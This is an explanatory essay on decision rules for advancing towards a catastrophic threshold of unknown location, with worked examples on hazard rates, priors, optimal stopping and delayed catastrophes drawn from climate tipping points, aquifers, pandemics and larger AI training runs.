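# Decision rules for approaching a catastrophic threshold of unknown location

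## The decision, and the quantities it depends on

A catastrophic threshold is a value of some quantity beyond which a large, irreversible loss follows. The quantity may be the temperature of the planet, the height of a water table, the number of people infected in an epidemic or the scale of an AI system. The decision is hard when each increase brings a benefit and a threshold may well lie ahead, but nobody knows where. Whoever controls the increase has to choose between advancing one more step, holding at the present level and retreating to a lower one. Economists have written about this choice since the 1970s, mostly in relation to natural resources and the climate. Computer scientists came to it by asking how a machine can learn about its surroundings without causing serious damage.

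*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) starts from a physical example, Greenland's ice sheet. Some amount of warming would greatly speed up its melting, but scientists cannot say how much. The world may have passed that point in the 1970s or may reach it in the near future. The reason to accept further warming is the production and consumption that the emissions make possible.

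The AI example is a larger training run. A developer has a model that has caused no disaster and could train the next one with ten times the computing power. The larger model would probably be more useful, but it might also be the first able to do harm that its makers could not reverse. The existence of such a threshold is less certain than in the ice example, where physics supplies a mechanism. One argument for a threshold comes from a theoretical paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which gives conditions under which virtually any goal defined by outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent pursuing it is capable enough. Under further conditions, capping the agent's capability prevents the catastrophe and can leave the agent useful. The result concerns agents that explicitly optimise such a goal, and the paper leaves open whether it carries over to the common practice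 of training a system for a while and then deploying it with frozen parameters.

### The terms

The notation of Liski and Salanié fits both examples. The *level*, Q, is how far the advance has gone, measured in degrees of warming or in the computation that went into a model. The *threshold*, S, is the level past which a catastrophe follows. The decision maker does not know S, and the *prior* is the probability distribution that describes their beliefs about it before any advance. F(Q) is the prior probability that the threshold is at or below Q, and f(Q) is the density, the probability per unit of level at Q.

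In AI policy, "threshold" usually means a line that people have chosen. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the current examples: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each name capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards, the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting line at 10^26. S is a fact about the world, so a chosen line may lie well short of it or beyond it.

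The *hazard rate* at level Q is the chance, per further unit of level, that the threshold lies there, given that the advance has not crossed it yet. It equals f(Q) / [1 − F(Q)]. The denominator is the probability of reaching Q safely, and dividing by it limits the calculation to cases where that has happened. For a small step, the hazard rate times the step's size gives the chance that the step ends in catastrophe.

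*Damage*, D, is the value lost if the catastrophe happens, compared with staying at the present level for ever. For example, if the present level yields 5 a year for ever, it is worth 100 at a discount rate of 5 per cent. If the world after the catastrophe were worth 20, the damage would be 80. D excludes gains from advances not yet made. Damage may also vary with the level. Liski and Salanié give the example of a skater on thin ice, who loses more if the ice breaks further from the shore.

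*Irreversibility* has several meanings in this literature. *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) uses it to mean that nobody can use the resource after the event. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) uses it in a milder sense, to mean that the system starts to behave differently and that bringing the level back down does not restore the old behaviour. Melted ice sheets, for example, do not grow back on any timescale that matters to policy. People adapt to such a shift, so the damage is the loss that remains after they have adapted as well as they can. The decision is hard under both meanings because returning to the old level does not bring back what crossing the threshold destroyed.

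The advance itself may also be irreversible. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, point out that greenhouse gases accumulate, and that present policies can slow the build-up but not reverse it. By contrast, an AI developer can withdraw a model and go back to an older one, at least until somebody publishes or steals the new one.

### What a safe advance teaches

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, so that each unit of level has a 1/100 probability of containing it. The decision maker advances to 40 and nothing happens. If a crossing would have shown at once, the threshold must lie between 40 and 100. That range had 60 per cent of the prior probability and now has all of it, so the hazard rate rises from 1/100 to 1/60 per unit. Statisticians call this truncation. It rules out the levels up to 40 and scales up the probabilities beyond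 40 by the same factor so that they sum to one.

| Level reached safely | Hazard rate per unit | Chance that the next 10 units contain the threshold | Average distance to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/100 | 10% | 50 |
| 40 | 1/60 | 17% | 30 |
| 60 | 1/40 | 25% | 20 |
| 80 | 1/20 | 50% | 10 |

Surviving to 40 shows that the ground already covered was safe, and it moves the average estimate of the threshold from 50 to 70. The chance of reaching 50 unharmed rises from one half to five in six. But the next ten units are more dangerous than the first ten were. The estimate has moved up by 20 while the decision maker has moved up by 40, so the expected distance to the threshold has shrunk.

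Economists use the same arithmetic in climate models. In *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) assume that each of three tipping points is equally likely to lie at any temperature between the highest already reached and 7.8°C of warming, because there is no scientific reason to think one temperature more likely than a similar one nearby. The chance that a step of warming crosses a given threshold is then the size of the step divided by the remaining range. Another half a degree of warming has a 7 per cent chance of crossing it when starting from 1°C and a 10 per cent chance when starting from 3°C.

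The hazard rate rises here because of the prior. Under a uniform prior, the decision maker is certain that the threshold lies below 100, so each safe advance leaves less room for it. Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, regards a rising hazard as the natural assumption for a mineral deposit, which has to run out somewhere. Under an exponential prior the hazard rate is constant, so a safe advance doesn't change the risk of the next step. The hazard rate can also fall, so that surviving one step makes the next one safer. This happens, for example, if a decision maker gives equal probability to two views, one on which each unit of advance carries a 1 in 20 risk and one on which it carries a 1 in 200 risk. After 40 safe units, the probability of the more dangerous view drops from a half to about 14 per cent, because so many safe units would be unlikely if that view were true.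 The hazard rate then falls from 2.75 per cent per unit to about 1.1 per cent.

There may also be no threshold. Lemoine and Traeger allow for this by treating the probability on levels that nobody will ever reach as the probability that no tipping point exists. Suppose that probability is one half in the running example, and the other half is spread evenly from 0 to 100. After a safe advance to 40, the probability that there is no threshold has risen to 62.5 per cent, but the hazard rate has also risen, from 1/200 to 1/160. The same evidence can therefore make one more optimistic about the whole enterprise and more worried about the next step. This kind of prior is probably more defensible for AI, since nobody has shown that a catastrophic scale must lie below any particular figure. A run of harmless models does not by itself show whether the next one is more or less risky than the last,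 because that also depends on what one believed about the threshold beforehand.

Policy can loosen even while the hazard rate rises. In the climate model of Wiskich (2019), learning that no tipping has occurred lowers the optimal carbon tax. This may be because the total remaining risk falls as the planner nears the intended stopping point. A planner who intends to stop at 50 faces a total risk of 50 per cent when starting from 0, but only 17 per cent after reaching 40 without tipping.

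In all these cases, an advance risks crossing the threshold only when it goes further than it has before. If it has already reached 40 and a crossing would have shown, then holding at 40 is safe, and so is falling back to 30 and returning to 40. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* that such moves also give no information about where the threshold lies. Learning more about its location requires going beyond 40, which brings back the risk.

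### Where the problem came from

Décamps and colleagues credit the first model of this kind to Murray Kemp, who in 1976 asked how to eat a cake of unknown size. The cake is a mineral deposit, the level is the amount eaten so far, and the threshold is the deposit's total size. Someone who knows the size of the cake, and prefers pleasure sooner to pleasure later, eats a little less each day. Kemp showed that consumption need not decline in this way when the size is unknown. In Kumar's later treatment, consumption eventually declines if the hazard rate keeps rising, stays constant if the rate is constant, and eventually grows if the rate keeps falling. Holding the level constant is not a useful option in Kemp's model, because it means eating nothing.

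In the same year Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, defined a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that reduces society's consumption to zero. The loss could be temporary, as with radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant, or permanent, as when a society inadvertently uses up a resource that has no substitute. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, trace the environmental line of research back to this paper. Cropper's pollution model differs from the cliff-edge picture in that holding pollution steady does not make the planner safe. Tsur and Zemel note that the catastrophe can occur while pollution is constant or even falling.

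Tsur and Zemel made holding steady a real alternative. In the 1990s they applied one idea to several problems. *Endangered species and natural resource exploitation* covers water diversion that might wipe out an animal population, the groundwater paper covers pumping that might let salt water into an aquifer, and *Accounting for global warming risks* covers a pollution level that might set off a climatic event. Because an aquifer refills, a manager can keep pumping exactly as much as flows in indefinitely. This adds no risk, since the event can happen only when the water falls below its lowest level on record.

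A manager who knows where the threshold lies heads for the same best water level from any starting point, whereas one who does not know faces an interval of levels at which it is best to stay put. In a worked example, this interval covers over 40 per cent of the range in which the informed manager would have kept drawing the water down. The uninformed manager stops pumping there because the threshold's location is unknown, even though more pumping would be worthwhile if the threshold were known to lie lower.

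### Four families of rules

Expected-value stopping maximises the average outcome by weighing the gain from the next step against the hazard rate times the damage. It requires a prior over the threshold's location and estimates of the gain and the damage.

A fixed safe limit is a maximum level set in advance, with a margin for error, as the "planetary boundaries" are for the Earth system. Setting one doesn't require probabilities for every possible location of the threshold. But the limit protects only if it is below the threshold, so its user must have some defensible idea of how low the threshold could be.

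Certified exploration is designed so that, with high probability, every level visited is safe. The decision-maker advances only to levels that can be inferred to be safe from measurements at earlier levels. This requires a measurable safety margin and a bound on how sharply the margin can change from one level to the next.

Rules that respond to warnings change the pace or direction of the advance when a signal suggests that the threshold is near. To use such a rule well, a decision maker must know how often the signal fails to appear when the threshold is near and how often it appears when the threshold is far away.

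Actual policies mix these approaches. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of Magic, an AI company. When its models pass set scores on certain benchmarks, Magic will begin testing them for dangerous capabilities. If it has not developed adequate tests by then, it will halt further development until they are ready. The benchmark scores are a fixed line meant to ensure that a warning system exists before development continues. The assessment credits Magic with a clear commitment to halt if the tests are not ready, but finds the policy vague about how much mitigation would be enough once a test detects a dangerous capability.

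### The questions to settle, in order

Which rule fits depends on the situation, and the answers to the early questions limit what the later ones can contribute.

1. Does a crossing show at once? Truncation depends on it. If the catastrophe takes years to appear, as it may with Greenland, a quiet record is weaker evidence, and Guillouet and Martimort show that it is weakest when most of the advance is recent.

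2. Can the prior be trusted? Lemoine and Traeger point out that people have no record of having recently crossed such a threshold, and that abrupt changes are hard to forecast. Titton (2026) holds that for many climate tipping points it is difficult to assign prior probabilities at all. A stopping rule will turn an invented prior into an exact-looking stopping point without complaint.

3. Is there a measurable safety margin? Where one exists, and changes smoothly with the level, measurements can do part of the work that the prior would otherwise have to do.

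4. Are there warnings? A signal can help even if nobody can measure the margin itself, provided that somebody has checked how often it fails.

5. Are there rivals? The first four questions assume one decision maker who controls the level. If several parties are advancing, one of them can hold while the others carry on towards the same threshold, and the party that held still suffers the damage.

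## Whether to take the next step when a crossing shows at once

A planner who has reached level Q without harm can hold there safely, or go a little further and then hold. The choice depends on the gain g(Q) from one more unit of level, the hazard rate h(Q), and the damage D(Q).

For a small step of size s, the chance that the step contains the threshold is about h(Q) × s. If it does, the planner loses D(Q). If it does not, the planner gains g(Q) × s. The expected change is therefore about

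s × [g(Q) − h(Q) × D(Q)]

and the planner should advance as long as the gain from one more unit exceeds the hazard rate times the damage. Liski and Salanié give the rule in this form for catastrophes that strike without delay. Their gain has two parts. One is the immediate benefit of the advance, such as the consumption that comes with higher emissions. The other is the lasting effect of a higher level, discounted and added up over the future. This part can be negative, because a warmer climate does ordinary harm even if no ice sheet collapses. So g is already net of the foreseeable costs, and h × D is a further cost for the risk.

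In one case, holding level Q is worth 80 + Q, a catastrophe leaves nothing, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Each extra unit adds 1, the damage is 80 + Q, and the hazard rate is 1/(100 − Q). At level 0, the expected loss from one more unit is 80/100, or 0.8, which is less than the gain. At 10 it is 90/90, equal to the gain, and beyond 10 it is larger. The planner should therefore go to 10 and stop, with a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe on the way.

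The value of the whole plan confirms this. A planner who intends to stop at Q gets there safely with probability (100 − Q)/100 and then has 80 + Q, so the plan is worth (100 − Q)(80 + Q)/100. This is 80 for staying at 0, 81 for stopping at 10, 80 for stopping at 20, and 65 for stopping at 50.

Under the best plan, the planner accepts a 10 per cent chance of losing everything to raise the expected value from 80, the value of not moving, to only 81. Stopping at 5 would halve the risk and lower the expected value by just 0.25. Going on to 15 would lower it by the same amount and raise the risk to 15 per cent. Expected value alone gives no reason to prefer stopping at 5 to going on to 15, though most people would probably want one.

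The rule assumes small steps are available. From 0, a single jump of 20 has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 20 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 80, so its expected gain is zero. Any larger jump is worse than staying put. So someone who can move only in steps of 25 should stay at 0, even though someone who can move one unit at a time should go to 10.

### When one step ahead is far enough to look

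The calculation compares stopping now with stopping one step later, and ignores every plan that goes further. The theory of optimal stopping, which studies when to take a reward that changes over time, calls this shortcut the "one-stage look-ahead rule". *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of lecture notes, describes the rule as stopping as soon as the current reward is at least as good as the expected reward from continuing for exactly one more stage. In a problem with a last stage, the rule is optimal if the problem is monotone, meaning that once stopping beats continuing for one more stage, it does so at every later stage.

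*Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1* sets out the burglar problem, a close relative of the threshold problem. Each burglary brings a random haul and a fixed chance of arrest. An arrest wipes out the burglar's fortune, so a burglar who never retires ends up with nothing. Suppose the average haul is 10 and the chance of arrest is 10 per cent. Another burglary is worthwhile until the fortune reaches 90, where a 10 per cent chance of losing 90 balances a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10. Since the fortune can only grow until an arrest, once it is large enough to justify retiring, it stays large enough. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) lists the burglar problem among the classical problems that monotone stopping is known to solve.

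A threshold problem is monotone if, as the level rises, the hazard rate h and the damage D never fall and the gain g from a further unit never rises. Under these conditions, once h × D is at least as large as g, it remains so at every higher level. Liski and Salanié assume all three.

If the hazard rate can fall, the shortcut may give a badly wrong answer. For example, if the value is still 80 + Q, there might be an 80 per cent chance of no threshold and a 20 per cent chance of one somewhere between 0 and 10. At level 0 the hazard rate is 0.02 per unit and the expected loss from the next unit is 1.6, so a planner who looks one step ahead doesn't move. But anyone who gets past 10 faces no further risk. A plan to go to 100 has an 80 per cent chance of reaching a value of 180, which makes it worth 144, compared with 80 for staying put. The early steps are therefore worth taking as part of this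 plan, even though none of them would be worth taking on its own.

The same error can occur if the damage falls as the level rises, for instance because people build defences, or if the gain rises because most of the benefit arrives only at the end. In either case the planner has to compare whole plans.

The definition of damage, D, leaves out the lost chance to advance further, but in a monotone problem this doesn't change the decision. A catastrophe at level 5, for example, destroys both the value of holding at 5 and the chance to go on to 10, and D includes only the first loss. Below the stopping level, one more step already beats stopping, so the planner goes on. At the stopping level, no further advance is worthwhile, so D omits nothing of value.

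### Where the planner comes to rest

In the example, a planner who starts at 0 stops at 10. What should a planner do if they were already at 30 before anybody thought about thresholds?

The planner should stay at 30. Another unit would still add 1, but the expected loss is now 110/70, or about 1.6. Going back to 10 would give up 20 units of value and remove no risk, because 30 has proved safe. The same reasoning holds at every safe level above 10.

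This is the interval result that Tsur and Zemel first proved in the 1990s and Liski and Salanié prove again under weaker assumptions. The interval's lower end is the level where the gain equals the hazard rate times the damage. Its upper end is the level the planner would choose if no catastrophe were possible. The planner advances to the lower end if below the interval and stays put if inside it. If above it, the planner retreats to the upper end, because higher levels aren't worth having even without the risk. In the example, benefits always rise with the level, so the interval has no upper end. If benefits peaked at 60, the interval would run from 10 to 60.

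The interval exists because a step into new territory carries an expected loss of h × D, which a step back doesn't recover. Two planners with the same aims and the same prior can therefore stay at different levels forever because they started in different places. The planner at 30 is better off than the one who stopped at 10, but this doesn't show that going to 30 was wise. A plan to reach 30 from 0 is worth 77.

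Tsur and Zemel (2002), in *Endangered aquifers*, return to the aquifer that seawater may enter if pumping lowers the water too far. If the manager knows the critical level, the best policy is to pump until the water is just above it and then take only what flows in, whether the seawater would ruin the aquifer or merely require an expensive clean-up. If the critical level is unknown, the best place to stop pumping depends partly on the size of the damage. When the expected loss is large enough, the manager of a full aquifer should never draw it down.

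The manager in this model also slows down while approaching the edge of the interval and never reaches it. If the critical level lies further down, the manager never finds out that the policy was safe.

All of this depends on the risk being a *step hazard*, which arises only from moving to new levels. Tsur and Zemel also consider what amounts to a *state hazard*, as in Cropper's pollution model, where the chance of catastrophe depends on the current level, so holding steady is not safe. The interval then shrinks to a single best level, to which the manager returns from either side. In most cases the manager is more cautious than without the risk. But if the chance of ruin is the same at every level, caution does not reduce it, and the manager should pump harder to get as much as possible before the catastrophe. Their later review, *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats* (2021), likewise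 finds that the characteristics of a threat strongly affect the best response to it.

### What learning adds to the plan

With a step hazard and no delay, the planner can settle the whole plan at the start. As long as nothing has happened, the planner learns only that the advance has been safe so far, which the plan already allowed for. A planner who set out for 10 and has reached 5 faces an expected loss of 85/95 from the next unit, still less than 1, and so continues to 10. Tsur and Zemel prove that, in general, the planner never needs to revise the original plan before the catastrophe strikes.

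Learning does affect the plan's value. The planner can count on 90 permanently at level 10 only because arriving safely proves that level 10 is safe. Rogers (2013), in *Managing ecological systems with unknown threshold locations*, uses simulations of a shallow lake that receives phosphorus from farmland to compare decision makers who learn in this way with others who do not. Those who learn generally accept a greater risk of crossing the threshold, whatever prior they start with. One likely reason is that they can stay at explored levels without further risk, so a planner who ignored that evidence would undervalue exploration. But the finding does not justify going past the stopping level in the running example, because the calculation already includes the value of staying at explored levels.

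### How the prior's shape changes the answer

The stopping level of 10 came from a uniform prior. If the planner instead uses an exponential prior with a mean of 100, the hazard rate is 1/100 at every level. The expected loss from one more unit is then (80 + Q)/100, which reaches 1 at level 20. The planner goes twice as far as under the uniform prior and runs a total risk of about 18 per cent.

Now suppose the prior has a fat tail, meaning that very distant thresholds keep a substantial probability. Let the chance that the threshold lies beyond Q be 100/(100 + Q). The hazard rate is then 1/(100 + Q), which falls as the advance continues. The expected loss from one more unit is (80 + Q)/(100 + Q). This is below 1 at every level, so there is always a reason to take another step.

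| Prior | Hazard rate at Q | Stopping level | Total risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 100 | 1/(100 − Q) | 10 | 10% | 81 |
| Exponential, mean 100 | 1/100 | 20 | 18% | 82 |
| Fat-tailed | 1/(100 + Q) | none | rises towards 100% | rises towards 100 |

Under the fat-tailed prior, a plan to stop at 100 is worth 90 and a plan to stop at 900 is worth 98. The expected value keeps rising towards 100 as the stopping point moves further out, but never reaches it. Yet a planner who follows the rule and never stops is certain to cross the threshold and end up with nothing. No plan is best, because any plan that stops can be improved by stopping later. This example shows what can go wrong when a problem has no last stage, a case where *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* notes that the look-ahead rule needs extra conditions.

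Imposing a limit restores a best plan, though perhaps not one that anybody would want. If the benefits run out at 900, the planner maximises expected value by going to 900, with a 10 per cent chance of surviving. A survivor has 980, so the plan has an expected value of 98, which is higher than a certain 80.

The three priors are almost impossible to tell apart at the start. Each has a hazard rate of 1/100 at level 0, and the chance of getting safely to 10 is 90 per cent under the uniform prior, 90.5 per cent under the exponential and 91 per cent under the fat-tailed one. A planner who is unsure which prior to believe and reaches 10 unharmed has therefore learned almost nothing about which is right. But the planner would stop at 10 under the uniform prior and never stop under the fat-tailed one. In this example, the decision depends on the prior's tail, which is the probability it places on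 distant thresholds, about which the planner has no experience.

The stopping level depends on the width of the prior as well as its shape. If the uniform prior runs from 0 to 200 instead of 0 to 100, the stopping level rises from 10 to 60 and the total risk triples to 30 per cent. If the prior runs only from 0 to 80, the planner should not move at all.

Changes in the damage can be just as decisive. With the fat-tailed prior, the planner should still never stop if the catastrophe leaves a value of −19, but should never start if it leaves −21. The hazard rate falls in proportion as the stakes grow, so whichever term is larger at level 0 stays larger at every later level. With the uniform prior, going from −19 to −21 only moves the stopping level from 0.5 to 0.

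The decision also depends on the planner's attitude to risk. A planner who maximises the expected square root of value, a common way to represent moderate aversion to risk, should stay at 0 under all three priors.

Décamps and colleagues assume in their theorems that the danger of the next step grows as the advance continues, which excludes cases where it does not. They describe this assumption as standard in models of tipping points, and it suits Kumar's mineral deposit. But where the threshold could be very distant or might not exist, the planner needs an argument for the assumption. Without one, the result that there is a single level at which to stop may not hold.

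### The rule inside a climate model

Real climate policy has no single number for the value of a level, and no planner sets the temperature directly. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch your step*, put the same trade-off into DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. Each period, the policymaker chooses how much to consume, invest and spend on cutting emissions.

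In the 2012 working-paper version, Lemoine and Traeger model two kinds of tipping point. In one, warming sets off feedbacks, so that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 4, 5 or 6°C instead of 3°C. In the other, oceans and land take up 25, 50 or 75 per cent less carbon dioxide than before. Lemoine and Traeger first calculate the best policy for a world that has already tipped. They then use the value of that world to find the best policy before tipping, so the damage from tipping is a result of the model.

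The policymaker starts with a uniform prior for the threshold, from the highest temperature so far to 4.27°C of warming, with a mean of 2.5°C. Each time the temperature rises without crossing the threshold, the lower end of this range moves up to the new temperature.

Emitting another tonne then has two extra costs. First, it raises the chance of tipping, at a cost equal to the change in that chance times the loss of value from tipping, which is h × D again. Second, the extra tonne may do more harm in a world that has tipped than in one that has not, though in the simulations this cost is negligible in the current period. Much of the increase in the tax comes from the effect of today's emissions on the chance of tipping in later periods.

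Without tipping points, the best carbon tax for 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. It is $13.5 with the strongest feedback tipping point and $14 with the strongest weakening of the carbon sinks. Peak warming falls from 3.3°C to 2.8°C with the feedback tipping point and to 3.0°C with the weakened sinks. The published article reports the same maximum reduction in peak warming, 0.5°C, and finds that the possibility of tipping raises the tax by more as time goes on. For the feedback tipping point, this is because tipping does more damage when there is more carbon dioxide in the air. If the climate becomes more sensitive while there is still little, a sharp cut in emissions can limit the harm, but later cuts can't prevent the harm from carbon dioxide that has already built up.

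The model's planner is less cautious than the half-degree reduction in peak warming may suggest. The prior implies that warming in 2005 was about 0.7°C. From there, a path that peaks at 2.8°C has a nearly 60 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, compared with just over 70 per cent for a path that peaks at 3.3°C. Lemoine and Traeger plot temperature paths for a world that happens not to tip. Accepting these odds of crossing makes sense only because tipping in this model is a harmful change that people live through, so it would be a mistake to apply the result to a catastrophe that leaves nothing.

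The prior's width matters here, as in the running example. When Lemoine and Traeger lower its upper bound to 3°C, the 2015 tax rises to as much as $16.5 and peak warming falls to just above 2.5°C. As they raise the bound towards 9°C, the best policy approaches the one for a world without tipping points. They separately consider aversion to uncertainty about the prior itself.

They also find the resting interval, but only in a simplified version of the model where temperature responds to carbon dioxide at once. There, the best policy holds temperature for most of a century at the highest level known to be safe. In the full model the climate responds slowly, and temperature peaks only when the concentration of carbon dioxide is already falling. Holding temperature steady after that would usually require emissions to rise again, which isn't worthwhile, so the resting interval disappears.

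### Several controls, and levels that move by themselves

So far the planner has had one quantity to advance. *Dynamic optimisation in the presence of threshold effects* (Nævdal 2006) allows for several, so the threshold is a curve of unknown location in a space with one dimension for each quantity. Nævdal applies this to two greenhouse gases whose combined warming may cause the West Antarctic Ice Sheet to disintegrate. He derives necessary conditions for the best policy, but a policy that meets them may still not be the best.

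With more than one control, the planner also has to decide how to divide the available risk among them. Suppose a tonne of one gas brings a benefit of 1 and adds one unit to the combined level, while a tonne of a second brings 1.5 and adds two units. The second gas brings more benefit per tonne but less per unit of risk, so the planner should use the first. If the benefit per tonne declines with use, the planner should divide emissions so that the last tonne of each gas brings the same benefit per unit of added risk.

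Décamps and colleagues drop a different assumption. In their model, a resource stock rises and falls at random, and the planner can extract any amount at any moment, including a large amount all at once (singular control). If the stock ever falls to an unknown tipping point, the planner is left with a less productive resource. The present stock and the lowest stock so far describe the situation. Extracting nothing is not completely safe, because chance alone may take the stock to a new low. In the simplest case, the planner lets a cushion build up above the record low and extracts only what exceeds that cushion. The cushion is smaller than it would be if the planner knew that the tipping point lay exactly at the record low, because the tipping point may be lower.

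When the stock is large, the planner may want to reduce it quickly to some target. There may or may not be a best way to do this, depending on what the planner would want after tipping. Suppose the target is 40, and after tipping the planner would want to run the stock down to 30. A single large extraction down to 40 does no harm even if it passes the tipping point, because the planner would have taken that much in either case.

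Now suppose that after tipping the planner would want to keep a stock of 60. If the tipping point is at 55, a single extraction down to 40 removes 15 units that the planner would rather have kept. Lowering the stock gradually and stopping the moment it tips would avoid this loss. But slower extraction delays income, so any given speed is worse than a slightly faster one, while an instantaneous jump brings back the risk of overshooting. There is therefore no best policy, but Décamps and colleagues show that the planner can get as close as desired to the highest possible value by extracting continuously at a very high rate. This works only because the planner sees the tipping at once and can stop immediately.

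## How the rule changes when the catastrophe comes after a delay

The stopping level of 10 in the running example depends on a crossing being visible at once, which is not true of some real thresholds. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* estimates that the Greenland ice sheet's transition would take several hundred to thousands of years after it passes its threshold. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* states with high confidence that ice sheets, including those in Greenland and West Antarctica, have thresholds for irreversible collapse, and warns that the world may already have crossed some of them.

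So a planner who has reached 40 without harm may not be safe there. The threshold may lie further on, or past steps may have triggered a catastrophe that has not struck yet.

### How much a quiet period proves

In Liski and Salanié's model, the planner observes the catastrophe but not the earlier crossing of the threshold. The delay between the two follows an exponential distribution, so a pending catastrophe has the same chance of striking within the next year however long ago the crossing happened. With a mean delay of 10 years, that chance is a little under 10 per cent.

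The *legacy* is the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has struck. Let M be the highest level reached so far, and let p be the probability, judged before any advance, of getting to the present date unharmed. There are two ways to get there. The threshold may lie beyond M, which has probability 1 − F(M), or the planner may have crossed it and the delay may still be running. The legacy is the share of p that comes from the second possibility:

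legacy = 1 − [1 − F(M)] / p

Suppose the planner in the running example moves suddenly from 0 to 40. At first no catastrophe has had time to occur, so p is 1 and the legacy is 40 per cent. A triggered catastrophe has a 37 per cent chance of still being pending after ten years. By then, the probability that a catastrophe has been triggered and is still pending has fallen from 40 per cent to about 15, and p is about 75 per cent. The legacy is therefore about 20 per cent after ten quiet years, and it falls to 8 per cent after twenty.

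| Route to level 40 | Legacy | Chance that a catastrophe strikes within a year | Chance that the next unit contains the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden move, just now | 40% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Steady advance over the past 20 years | 22% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Sudden move 10 years ago | 20% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Sudden move 20 years ago | 8% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Any route, if a crossing shows at once | 0 | 0 | 1.7% |

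Just after a sudden move, the planner has learned nothing, and the next unit carries the same 1 per cent risk as it did at the start. As quiet years pass, it becomes more likely that the threshold lies ahead, so holding becomes safer, while the risk of advancing another unit climbs towards 1/60. The chance that past moves have already triggered a catastrophe is largest after a fast recent advance. The same would be true for an AI developer that scaled up faster than harms could appear.

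Liski and Salanié chose the exponential delay because it keeps the mathematics tractable, but it may make the first quiet years seem more informative than they are. If the delay were always exactly 30 years, the legacy after the move to 40 would stay at 40 per cent for 30 years and then drop to zero. If an ice sheet takes centuries to respond, a few calm decades are only weak evidence that the threshold has not been crossed.

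### The two costs of another unit

If no catastrophe is pending, another unit may trigger one. If one is already pending, another unit cannot trigger it again, but may add to what the planner will lose when it strikes. Liski and Salanié's stopping condition weights these two costs by the legacy. The planner stops where

g = w × [(1 − legacy) × h × D + legacy × D′]

Here g is the gain from one more unit, h the hazard rate and D the damage, as before. D′ is the increase in damage per unit of level. The factor w discounts the loss because it comes later. It equals 1/(1 + r × m), where r is the discount rate and m the mean delay. If r is 5 per cent and m is 10 years, w is two-thirds.

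In the running example, the damage is 80 + Q, so D′ is 1. If the legacy is zero, the planner stops at level 28, where two-thirds of h × D equals 1. Delay alone raises the stopping level from 10 to 28 and the chance of triggering the catastrophe from 10 to 28 per cent.

Liski and Salanié define three benchmark levels. Q_N is the level the planner would choose if no catastrophe were possible. Q_D is the target of a planner who knows that a catastrophe is on its way. Q_E is the stopping level of a planner who knows that no past step has triggered one. The table gives them for the running example, assuming that benefits end at 100, and for a variant in which the catastrophe causes a further loss of 4 for each unit of level the planner still holds when it strikes.

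| Benchmark | Running example | Variant with the further loss |
|---|---|---|
| Q_N | 100 | 100 |
| Q_D | 100 | 0 |
| Q_E | 28 | 11 |

In the running example, a doomed planner would go to 100, because a catastrophe leaves nothing regardless of the level, so retreating would only give up benefits. In the variant, a doomed planner would retreat to 0. Liski and Salanié prove separate theorems for cases where Q_E is below Q_D and cases where it is above.

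### Fatalism

When Q_E is below Q_D, the level never falls along the best path, and it settles between the two. The stopping level is higher when the legacy at the moment of stopping is larger. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, because a planner who will probably face the catastrophe anyway, and can do little to reduce the damage, has little reason to give up the benefits available before it happens.

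The planner's own advance creates some of this legacy. If the planner in the running example can move at any speed, the best single jump from 0 is to 35, past the benchmark of 28, because at 35 there is already a 35 per cent chance that the catastrophe is pending. A very slow advance would create almost no legacy and stop close to 28.

Suppose two planners are both at 32, but one has just arrived and has a legacy of 32 per cent, while the other arrived twenty years ago and has a legacy of 6 per cent. The first should continue to 35 and the second should stay at 32. If the first waits about five years and no catastrophe occurs, that planner should stay at 32 too.

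By the same logic, the best plan can be one that makes the catastrophe certain. Suppose benefits continue up to level 200, but the threshold still lies somewhere below 100. Going straight to 200 guarantees the catastrophe, but it also brings large benefits for ten years on average. Those benefits are worth 93, while stopping at 35 is worth 88. Liski and Salanié find the same pattern in a model of an uncertain carbon budget, where the planner can emit only a limited amount each year and the benefits never run out. Above a critical legacy, the planner emits at the maximum rate forever.

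They also apply the theorem to a pandemic in which too many infections may cause the health system to collapse. In one simulation, the planner gives great weight to production and would let infections rise to 300 (in the model's units) if there were no risk of collapse. With that risk, the planner stops the rise at 50 if it knows that no collapse is pending and at 110 if it knows that one is.

Liski and Salanié suggest that such beliefs might explain why Sweden was lenient early in the Covid-19 pandemic while Finland and Norway were strict. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable, which resembles a belief in a high legacy. This example illustrates the theory but hardly tests it. If retreat had effectively reduced the damage, the country with the higher legacy should have had the stricter lockdown under the second theorem.

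### Whether a later loss should count for less

The move from 10 to 28 comes entirely from the factor w, so it is only as good as the case for discounting the loss. With the yearly benefits unchanged and no legacy, the stopping level in the running example would be:

| Mean delay | Discount rate 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 28 | 14 | 10 |
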